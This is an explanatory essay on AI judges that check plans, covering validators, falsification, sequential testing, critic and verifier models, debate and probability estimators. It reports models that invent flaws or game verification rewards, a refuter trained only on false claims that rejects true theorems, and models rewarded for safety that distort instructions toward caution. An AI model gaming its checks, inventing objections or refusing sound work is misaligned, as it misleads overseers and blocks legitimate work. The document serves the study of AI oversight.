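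| 3. Switch the applications over | The new server is running | Yes | No application uses the old server |
| 4. Delete the original database | No application uses the old server, and every table on it is also on the new one | No: invoices is missing | None, because the check stops here |

A real database would carry out the deletion anyway. Whoever described the action included the second precondition of step 4 because they thought deleting was safe only if it held.

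The simplest validators return only "valid" or "invalid". VAL can also identify which part of a complicated precondition failed. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine that cannot start processing only because nobody has switched it on. VAL's advice names the missing condition but lets the planner choose how to meet it. For the database plan, the advice would be to get invoices onto the new server before step 4. *SCOPE* (2026), a planning system, uses the same type of validator, which returns the number of the failing action, the missing conditions and any unmet goals. SCOPE then runs the plan in a simulator and uses both kinds of feedback to revise it.

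Some conditions have to hold throughout an action, so checking them only at the start and end isn't enough. In one of VAL's examples, t⁴ − 3t + 1 must stay above zero while t goes from 0 to 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so the validator has to check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in between. Howey and colleagues needed this for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from sunlight while its instruments drained it. The battery could have plenty of charge at the start and end of a plan but drop below the safe minimum in between.

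A plan can also reach its goal but leave something unfinished. Under the rules in *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003), a plan is valid only if it ends every action it starts. A migration plan that puts the company's website into maintenance mode and never takes it out would fail this check, even if all the data ended up in the right place.

A validator can pass a bad plan or fail a sound one if the description it works from is wrong. If somebody had written that the effect of step 1 is "a full copy of the database exists", all four steps would have passed, because the validator would have treated the planner's optimistic belief about the backup as a fact. Language models often get such descriptions wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning.

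### Searching for a run that fails

A validator of this kind follows a single run from a single starting situation, whereas engineers who test the control software of cars or aircraft usually want to know whether any permitted input can make the system break a requirement. They call the search for such an input falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods. Cyber-physical systems are physical machinery controlled by software. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait, 2026) describes a regular competition in which participants receive executable models and requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "at some point within an hour", and have to find inputs that violate the requirements.

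A simple pass or fail gives such a search little to go on, because a comfortable pass looks the same as a narrow one. Engineers therefore give each run a number, its robustness ρ. If x(t) is a measured quantity and c its limit, then

- for "x is always at least c", ρ is the smallest value of x(t) − c during the run
- for "x is at least c at some point", ρ is the largest value of x(t) − c during the run

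In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive ρ means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative ρ means that the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of ρ shows by how much the run satisfies or violates the requirement. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) defines falsifying the requirement as finding a starting condition and an input for which ρ is below zero.

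Suppose the new server must always have at least 20 GB free during the copy. The copy program works in batches and needs temporary space for each one, and the plan allows any batch size up to 30 GB. A judge simulates three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Free space after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours (GB) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 180, 120, 60, 90 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| 20 GB | 170, 100, 35, 80 | 35 − 20 = 15 |
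| 30 GB | 160, 85, 12, 70 | 12 − 20 = −8 |

The first two runs pass, but the drop from 40 to 15 suggests that larger batches are worth trying. The third run is a counterexample because the plan allows batches of 30 GB. If the plan had limited batches to 20 GB, the third run would not meet its conditions and would not be evidence against it.

It also helps to know when a run came closest to failing, which here is the third hour. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds this "critical time" to focus the search. It is harder to spot for more complicated requirements. The paper's example requires that, for every moment, a signal be at or above zero at some point between one and three time units later. This requirement is closest to failing at time 2, but the signal's value at time 3 determines how close. Lowering the signal at time 3 reduces the robustness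 from 0.6 to 0.54, slightly closer to a violation.

Robustness guides a search only when failure approaches gradually. The robustness of "every table is in the backup" would stay the same in run after run and then change all at once in the run where a table is missing, so the search would have to find that case by luck. A judge with access to the real backup file does better to open it. These searches also have no natural end when the plan is sound. The tools described in *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) stop when they detect a falsifying input. If they run out of time first, there may be no such input, or they may have looked in the wrong place. Any failure they find is a failure in the model, and somebody still has to confirm it on the real system.

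### Plans that claim only a probability

If a planner claims only that its plan is 95% likely to work, one failed run does not refute the claim. Suppose the claim is exactly right and a judge tries the plan 20 times on spare machines. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A judge that objected at the first failure would therefore raise a false alarm about most such true claims.

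Sometimes the judge doesn't need statistics. If the planner gives a 95% chance of success only because the backup might be incomplete, the judge can restore the backup to find out, and the forecast should then move close to 0% or 100%. The judge needs statistics when the result varies from run to run for reasons nobody can look up in advance, such as brief network faults.

Ideally, the judge would stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but this makes ordinary significance tests less reliable. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time if the judge fixes the number of runs in advance. A judge that checks after every run and stops at the first significant result will make this error more often, because each check is another chance to make it.

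An e-value solves this. It is a nonnegative number that the judge calculates from a test's result, and its average is at most 1 if the claim is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The judge multiplies the e-values from successive tests, which is like reinvesting the winnings, and objects only if the product reaches 1/α. If the claim is true, the chance that the judge ever objects is at most α, even if it decides after each test whether to continue.

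To test "at least 95% likely", the judge could bet that the true success rate is 80%. Each run then multiplies the total by the probability of its result at 80%, divided by the probability at 95%:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4
- a success multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

If the true rate is 95%, the average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, which is 1, as the definition requires. For α = 5%, the judge objects at 20. Suppose six runs give a success, a failure, two successes and two more failures. The total goes from 0.84 to 3.4, 2.8, 2.4, 9.6 and 38, so the judge objects after the sixth run. With only one failure in six runs, the total would have ended at 1.7. The choice of 80% affects how soon the judge can detect a false claim but not the limit on false alarms. If the true rate were 93%, the total would tend to shrink, and the judge would probably never detect that the claim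 was slightly too high.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that runs tests of this kind with language models. One agent takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and designs a test of something the hypothesis implies. It sees only the names and descriptions of the available data, not the data themselves, so that it cannot choose a test because of its result. A second model call checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the gene had no such role. POPPER turns the p-value into an e-value with the formula

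e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ lies between 0 and 1

The published figures fit κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p) for each test. In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1, so the running product started at 0.5. The second, with p = 0.0088, multiplied it by 5.3, to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth had p = 0.00047, and the reported product after it was 30.78. The formula gives about 61, but the reported figure would fit if the failed third test was counted as another factor of 0.5. Both values are well above the 10 needed for α = 10%.

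POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, that the gene does nothing, and treats success as support for the interesting claim. If a judge tested a plan this way, the plan would be the interesting claim, and refuting the null hypothesis would support it. That would favor an optimistic planner. To falsify a plan, the judge has to use the plan's own forecast as the null hypothesis, as in the 95% example.

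Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, with the allowed rate of false findings (α) set to 10%. On data shuffled to remove any real relationship, POPPER wrongly claimed a finding 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the time. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, gave false findings 17% to 31% of the time. On the real data, POPPER confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. The 10% limit applies only if each test is valid, which depends on the model. With the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, the error rate on one set of gene hypotheses was 78%. With the standard model but no relevance check, it was 34% on the same set. Among POPPER's failures, 36% came from misinterpreted p-values and 17% from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis. A judge could make the same mistakes and refute a sound plan with an irrelevant test.

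If a plan survives its tests, the judge can calculate how much that is worth. Let r be the plan's true failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, derives an upper limit from this by asking for the largest r that would still give a clean record with probability δ:

r ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ = 5%, 100 tests without a failure establish with 95% confidence that the plan fails at most 2.95% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. So 100 such tests are far too few to confirm a planner's claim of 99.9% reliability.

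The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions in which the plan will run. A judge that restores the same backup file 100 times has mostly repeated one test. The year of "success" entries in the backup log is no evidence that the job copied every table, because the log would have ended in "success" whether or not it had. The entries therefore can't be counted as 365 real tests, which would limit the failure rate to 0.8%. İşcan applies the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false.

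### Whether checking is easier than planning

The case for a judge often rests on the idea that checking a plan is easier than making one. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) states that validation "is often much cheaper than generating a valid plan". That paper uses a PDDL validator, and the statement is right for a validator that follows one run, because it has to check each step only once, while the planner may have had to try many sequences.

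Checking that the plan will work in every possible situation is a much larger task for the judge. With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, such as whether a database table is in the backup, there are more than a billion possible starting situations. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) analyzes how hard this task is. It calls a plan "optimistic" if it reaches the goal in at least one possible course of events, and "secure" if it does so in all of them. The table gives the paper's results for problems in which a computer can quickly tell whether a step is possible.

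| Task | Plans of fixed length | Plans of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Check one complete run | Quick | Quick for the length of the run |
| Find an optimistic plan | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Check that a given plan is secure | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Find a secure plan | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

These labels sort problems by how fast the work can grow with the size of the problem. For an NP-complete task, a computer can quickly confirm a solution once it has one, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a co-NP-complete task, the same is true of refutations. A single bad run proves that a plan is not secure, and a computer can check that run quickly, but finding it may take a very long search. Most researchers believe the Σ₂ᵖ and PSPACE classes are harder still. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time.

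Checking a plan is easier than planning when both are held to the same standard, because confirming that a plan is secure takes less computation than finding a secure one. But an optimistic planner works to a lower standard. It only has to find a short plan that succeeds if things go well, which is an NP-complete problem. A judge that has to rule out every failure faces a co-NP-complete problem, and there is no known reason why that should be easier. If even the result of a single step is hard to compute, the judge's problem moves into a class that researchers believe is harder than the planner's. These results describe the worst case, and many real plans have a flaw that is easy to find. Still, they explain why a judge can object quickly and with certainty once it finds a run that fails, but can seldom be as certain that there is none.

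In early tests, language models were much worse at refuting wrong solutions than at solving problems. In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a set of 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. For each program, the model had to produce an input that met the contest's rules and made the program give a wrong answer. The best models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, did this for about 9% of the programs, although o3-mini's contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the same problems. Showing o3-mini the correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

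That comparison makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was. Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48% from ratings rather than measuring it. They also favored programs that had passed all the contest's own tests before a human expert broke them, and removed those that random inputs could break, so the models were looking for unusually well-hidden mistakes. *CodeHacker* (2026) observes that for human programmers, too, breaking someone's program in a contest is often no easier than solving the original problem.

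One experiment in REFUTE shows how a judge's own errors can keep it from finding a real flaw. Sinha and colleagues told models to write their own slow but simple solution, generate random inputs, and look for one on which its output differed from that of the program they were trying to break. On average, 35% of the attempts ended in a counterexample that was invalid or did not break the program. In most of these cases, the model's simple solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare against the correct solution instead of its own, its success rate rose from 4% to 15%.

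Training can narrow the gap. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made practice problems by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, if continuous functions converge uniformly, their limit is continuous. Without the word "uniformly", the claim is false. The functions xⁿ between 0 and 1 are all continuous, but their limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. Removing a condition also narrows the model's search, because any counterexample must violate that condition. Otherwise, the original theorem would apply. Similarly, if the database plan would succeed given a complete backup, it can fail only when the backup is incomplete.

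During training, Li and colleagues gave their system partial credit for showing that a case violates the condition removed from the original statement, even if the system could not complete the refutation. They tested the trained system on 1,058 false or doubtful claims drawn from textbooks of counterexamples. The system had to write a proof that the program Lean could check, so it could fail even after finding the right case. It solved 222 claims at the first attempt, against 127 for the best existing model, and 302 within nine attempts, against 224. The system consisted of two small models, which sometimes got simple calculations wrong.

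Larger models do better on a newer test. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, removed conditions from university-level theorems in the same way, but the model only had to give a counterexample, which a short program checked. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families disproved between 42% and 58% of 201 false claims at the first attempt, and the best result with eight attempts was 77%. Training raised a four-billion-parameter model from 30% to about 50%, though an earlier training stage that used only refutations had left it unable to recognise true theorems. These claims were easier than REFUTE's programs, and the models were told what form a counterexample should take, so the rise from 9% on REFUTE to 58% here does not measure progress on a single task.

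Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at finding flaws. On Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, models that solved more valid problems also tended to reject more flawed ones, with large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. Part of that gap came from the answer form, since Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 once it could answer "flawed". A company could therefore choose badly if it picked a judge for its planning skill, or if it tested judges without offering "flawed" as an answer.

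Even a successful refutation leaves the company without a plan. İşcan tried 26 ways of selecting, testing and repairing programs written by small models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. None of them produced more correct programs than taking the first one that passed the visible tests. One reason was that on 16 of 30 hard tasks, the weaker model wrote no correct program in 16 attempts, so even a perfect judge could only have rejected them all.

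## Whether a judge should want only to find flaws

A planner loses something when it finds a flaw in its own plan. If the agent moving the company's database finds a table missing from the backup file, it has to repair the backup job, run it again and finish late. A refuter, a judge rewarded only for finding flaws, gains from the same discovery. In *Valence and beliefs*, Byrnes sees this advantage in a red team, whose members want the plan to fail.

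Byrnes also notes that people sometimes want to fail, and that their motivated reasoning then works in the opposite direction. His example is a small child who has to do something without help and acts as if they can't, to prove that the request was unreasonable. A judge that wants only to falsify plans likewise has a reason to run the tests that might expose flaws in a plan and skip the ones that might clear it. Howe and Carroll saw something similar when language models they had rewarded for playing safe distorted their instructions towards caution.

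How far the judge leans towards objecting depends on what a wrong objection costs it. Suppose it puts the chance of a flaw at p. It earns one point for objecting to a flawed plan, loses c points for objecting to a sound one, and gets nothing for staying silent. On average, an objection earns p − (1 − p)c, which is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a judge gains one point for each correct objection and loses c points for each wrong one. If c is zero, the judge scores best by objecting to every plan that has any chance of a flaw. If c is 1, it should object only when a flaw is more likely than not, and if c is 9, only when the chance of a flaw is above 90%. Designers can therefore reduce false alarms by raising c, but they can apply the penalty only if somebody finds out which objections were wrong.

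### What false alarms cost

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed. A judge objects to 90% of the flawed plans and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge objects | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Judge stays silent | 10 | 630 | 640 |

The judge catches nine flaws in ten, but only 90 of its 360 objections, or 25%, are right. The other 270 come from wrongly objecting to 30% of the sound plans, which are much more common than flawed ones. The judge is still informative, because 1.6% of the plans it lets through are flawed, compared with 10% of all plans.

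Whether such a judge is worth having depends on costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. They want it to raise the objections that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the loss that a correct objection prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking any objection, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to check an objection, and a false alarm causes another 10 minutes of delay. The 360 objections then take 165 hours, or 110 minutes for each flaw caught. That is worthwhile if the typical flaw would destroy a table of invoices, but not if it would put a file in the wrong folder. Checking all 1,000 plans for 20 minutes each would take an engineer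 333 hours.

The calculation assumes that somebody looks at every objection. When three out of four are wrong, people may stop looking, and then the judge no longer catches anything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that users will bypass a noisy system, and they accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. The share of correct objections also falls as the planner improves, even if the judge stays the same.

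| Flawed plans per 1,000 | Flaws caught | Sound plans objected to | Objections | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 30% | 360 | 25% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 105 | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 30% | 306 | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | about 56 | 11% |

Two cases show roughly how many false alarms people will tolerate. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders who reported security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) says they permanently ended the scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. In contrast, OpenAI's programmers change their code after 53% of the Codex reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions users leave on its comments are positive. A judge that is right 25% of the time falls between the two. People would probably accept it before an irreversible deletion, but not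 on every routine change.

If an objection stops the agent automatically, the judge has to object much less often. OpenAI also runs a judge called Auto-review, which decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it can work freely. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it. A judge that approved everything would score 100%, so OpenAI separately tests whether Auto-review stops dangerous actions in invented cases.

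A false-alarm rate of 30% is realistic for some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of systems that grade answers during training, cites one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Another grader made the opposite error more often, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often faulted correct programs, and that more detailed instructions, such as asking the model to explain its verdict and propose fixes, could make this worse.

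### A model trained only to refute

Zouak and colleagues show how far one-sided training can bias a model. They made 4,707 false claims, each by removing a condition from a true theorem. Each claim has its own verifier, a short Python program. The model answers with one line of code describing a mathematical object. The verifier checks whether the object meets each remaining condition and then whether the conclusion fails, returning "true" or "false" for each check. The object is a counterexample only if every value is "true". Verifying an answer takes about 0.13 seconds, so the verifier can also calculate rewards during training.

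Zouak and colleagues first trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 3,500 other false claims, comparing two reward schemes.

| Model's answer | Reward with partial credit | Reward for outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Conclusion fails, but so does a condition | 0.75 to just under 1.00 | 1 |
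| All conditions hold, but so does the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| "None" (no counterexample exists) | −0.20 | 0 |
| Code that does not run | about −1 | −1 |

They then tested the model on 201 new false claims and 347 true theorems. These are the results of one training run.

| | Before training | After imitation | Then partial credit | Then outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims refuted | 30% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
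| True theorems recognised, prompt as in training | 27% | 0% | 34% | 65% |
| True theorems recognised, asked "true or false?" | 36% | 21% | 73% | 84% |

Training by imitation barely improved the model's refutations, and afterwards the model failed to recognise any true theorem when the prompt resembled its training. For example, it offered the functions xⁿ as a counterexample to a true theorem about when a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit, although these functions violate one of the theorem's conditions. It had learned what a counterexample looks like without learning to check whether it had found one. When asked outright, it called 70% of the true theorems false, up from 2.6% before training.

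Reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward fixed this. Over four runs, the model recognised an average of 66% of the true theorems, compared with 33% for partial credit. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model earned when it was unsure. With partial credit, a failed counterexample could still earn 0.35, while answering "none" brought a penalty of 0.20, so the model scored better by always offering a counterexample. With the outcome-only reward, "none" carried no penalty. The model answered "none" for 10% of the false claims, compared with 2% under partial credit. Those answers were wrong, but answering "none" more readily also helped the model recognise true theorems.

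All the training claims in the experiment were false, so neither scheme ever rewarded the model for accepting a true one. Mixing in true theorems is the obvious remedy, but Zouak and colleagues did not try it because it would have removed the effect they were studying. The collapse therefore shows a risk of training only on false claims, but it does not prove that every refuter ends up rejecting everything. The advantage of the outcome-only reward also shrank to an uncertain four points when the question was "true or false?". On that question, the untrained model had run out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems, so part of the later improvement may come from learning to finish.

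The outcome-only scheme also rewarded some invalid counterexamples. In about 9% of its answers under this scheme, the model made the conclusion fail by breaking a condition. Another AI model wrote the verifiers, and one of the researchers rechecked 177 of their decisions and agreed with 173. The collapse also appeared in a second small model, Gemma-3-4B, but nobody knows whether larger models would behave the same way. A company that trained its judge only on records of failed migrations would repeat the first stage of this experiment.

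### Critics that invent flaws

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws than people who worked without help. When someone had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people spotted it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at describing what was wrong with it, and the gap didn't seem to shrink in larger models.

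McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise computer programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and training rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques like those they ranked highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who took a median of about 50 minutes per program. But it invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than the contractors.

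Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more inventions. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k leads to longer critiques, with fewer misses and more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Together, they invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone and wrote more complete critiques than contractors without help.

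CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it objected, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem, almost the same share as in the 1,000-plan example. A second rater without a critique marked down such answers only 6% of the time, so an objection was some evidence of a problem.

Trębacz and colleagues gave their AI critic the whole codebase and let it run code, whereas earlier reviewers had usually seen only the changed lines. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. They also argue that a judge that grades answers during training can be oversensitive, because no person has to read its objections, but one that comments on people's work needs to be right more often.

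### Objections that somebody can check

A judge can also reject a bad plan for an imaginary reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a verifier to score mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its own score and s an expert's. If it gave a bad proof the right score, it earned the full reward even when the flaw it described did not exist. In the database case, a judge could object that the new server has too little disk space when it has plenty. If the plan was flawed for another reason, a scheme that scored only the verdict would count this as a success, and the planner would try to fix the disk space instead of the real flaw.

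*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a collection of solutions, in subjects from surgery to contract law, in which experts have marked the errors. A model gets one score for deciding whether a solution is flawed and another for naming the error the expert found. Some programming problems come with an argument that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the model has to find the argument's mistake.

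A judge's motive matters much less if it has to produce a counterexample that somebody can check. An engineer can confirm in seconds that the invoices table is missing, however badly the judge wanted to find a flaw. In Agarwal's work, a test caught an error that argument had missed. Agarwal used AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software and had other agents try to refute each finding. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a weakness, which supposedly let an attacker decode messages by comparing the library's responses to altered copies of them. Another agent then compiled the library and tested it. Two tests with wrong keys gave identical responses, so an attacker would have had nothing to compare. Agarwal then made such tests a standard step.

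A critic can also learn from tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties a code critic's reward to the results of running the program. The critic showed no sign of gaming its reward, which the paper tentatively attributes to this link. But the method needs a test for every training problem, and many claims in plans, such as the claim that customers will put up with an outage, have no test.

Where no test exists, designers can at least require a judge to cite its evidence. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) paired a code reviewer with a critic that checked the review. In the first version, the critic could only agree or disagree. In one case, it endorsed the reviewer's vague worries and added another of its own. In another, the reviewer approved code that contained a real bug. The critic pointed out the bug, but the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code. The critic then dropped its objection,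 and the final review omitted the bug.

Qiu and Gill then required the critic to either cite code that contradicted the review or state that it had a concern without such evidence. If it raised a concern, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter. They scored the reviews against human reviewers' comments on 100 real code changes, with 1 as a perfect match. Under this rule, the score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, while a single reviewer with no critic scored 0.495. They wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

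A strict demand for proof would discard some justified doubts. OpenAI's summary critics could detect flaws that they failed to describe, and such a rule would have barred them from reporting those flaws. Qiu and Gill's rule discards fewer justified doubts because an unproven concern starts a search for evidence.

### Paying two opponents

Refuters can also reject real flaws. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected one in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent assigned to build the strongest case for the flaw found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it. Agarwal had to restore the finding by hand, because the procedure had no automatic way to restore a claim the refuters had rejected.

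The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed rewarding both sides, in a scheme he calls adversarial collaboration. He imagines an employer with much smarter staff. Team A earns a reward for a proposal the employer thinks is good, and team B earns one for convincing the employer that it isn't. Ideally, team B knows everything team A knows and can follow its thinking. Team B has to find a serious flaw, because almost any proposal could be slightly better.

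Christiano expects team B to try every trick, including emotional appeals and claims that a problem is grave but too subtle to explain. One of his safeguards is to allow a tie, in which the employer drops the proposal but doesn't reward team B. In the database case, the company could postpone the deletion after a vague warning without teaching its judge that vague warnings earn rewards. Another safeguard is to bring in a new team A after each rejection, so that the first team gains nothing when its plan is rejected. Even with these safeguards, if team A is rewarded only when a plan survives criticism, it may design plans whose problems team B cannot explain.

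Debate is a related scheme, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue in front of a third party, who decides which is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a weaker model as this third party, the arbiter. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A critic built on the same strong model was then free to agree or disagree. For comparison, the arbiter also decided after hearing only the proposer.

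Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The arbiter's score, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, rose by 7 to 16 points. The arbiter accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones. The arbiter also relied on the critic's view and checked the answer itself much less often. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

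Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helped most in earlier experiments when the debaters could see a text that the arbiter couldn't, and less when the arbiter could see it too. Some of those earlier gains may therefore have come from quoting hidden evidence. A critic with access to the backup file could help in the same way, by showing the list of tables to an arbiter that had seen only the log.

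### Asking for a probability

An estimator gives the chance that a plan will fail, and its reward depends on accuracy in both directions. Suppose it reports the probability q and then scores ln q if the plan fails and ln(1 − q) if it succeeds. If the real chance of failure is p, its average score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p, so the estimator does best by reporting what it believes. If its designers counted failures double because they worried more about misses, the best report would be 2p / (1 + p). An estimator that believed the chance of failure was 25% would then report 40%.

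Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, draw the same line between having a goal and having none. In their view, a classifier trained with an ordinary score of this kind has no goal, while one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. They describe a system that LawZero, the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building from a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and the design tolerates some that are misleading or self-serving. The estimator only assigns probabilities, and the generator needs its approval to act. For the database plan, the generator could act as a refuter by listing ways the migration might fail, and the estimator would assign a probability to each.

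LawZero also plans to rewrite the training data so that each statement comes with its source. The system would learn that the log recorded a success, and would have to infer from other evidence whether the backup was complete. The planner in the database case failed to make this distinction.

Keeping the estimator neutral is harder because forecasts can affect the events they describe. If it predicts that the migration will fail, the company repairs the backup and the migration succeeds. An estimator trained on the effects of its forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. LawZero therefore wants to train it without feedback on those effects. It would answer conditional questions, such as how likely failure would be if it answered "25%". Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. In March 2026, LawZero was still building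 the system and testing its components.

If the judge gives a probability of failure, the company can decide how much risk to accept. It might accept a 25% chance of failure for a change it can undo in a minute but not for deleting a database. A refuter's objection depends on both the judge's belief about the plan and the penalty its designers chose for false alarms.

But an estimator may not look for the flaw. If it reported 10% for each of the 1,000 plans, it would be right on average without identifying any of the bad ones. The score gives it some reason to do better, since this approach scores −0.33 on average and perfect knowledge would score 0. An estimator that could open the backup file without penalty would improve its expected score by doing so. The Scientist AI, though, is meant to have no drive to resolve uncertainty by acting on the world. When two theories fit its evidence equally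 well, it averages over them. It might therefore report a serious doubt about the backup but leave it to someone else to open the file.

### Whether planning and fault-finding can be separated

Byrnes doubts that a single system can cleanly separate planning from looking for failures. One reply is that two systems can have different motives. The planner's reward can depend on how the migration goes and the judge's on how accurate its objections are, so neither has to balance planning against finding failures.

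That moves part of the problem to the designers, who have to decide how much computing time each system gets and when the judge has looked long enough. The judge also has to plan. To test the backup, it chooses a machine, restores the file and predicts what a good copy would contain. If the judge is rewarded for objections, it may be as optimistic about them as the planner is about the migration.

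Shao and colleagues' results give some support to both views. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model to assess itself honestly, basing the reward on the verifier's judgement. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and admitted it could earn 24% of the full reward, while one that claimed the same proof was perfect earned nothing.

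After this training, the model could use its own scores to identify its better proofs, and in the final experiments a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. One system can therefore learn to do both jobs on a common scale of reward, much as Byrnes expects of a system with good habits of self-criticism. But the model learned this from a separate verifier that gained no reward from calling the proofs correct.

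### Who checks the judge

Shao and colleagues dealt with invented flaws by adding a second judge, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the flaws described by the first judge, the verifier, exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct verdict backed by an imaginary flaw received little or no reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The ratings may overstate the improvement because they came from the meta-verifier, which also helped set the reward.

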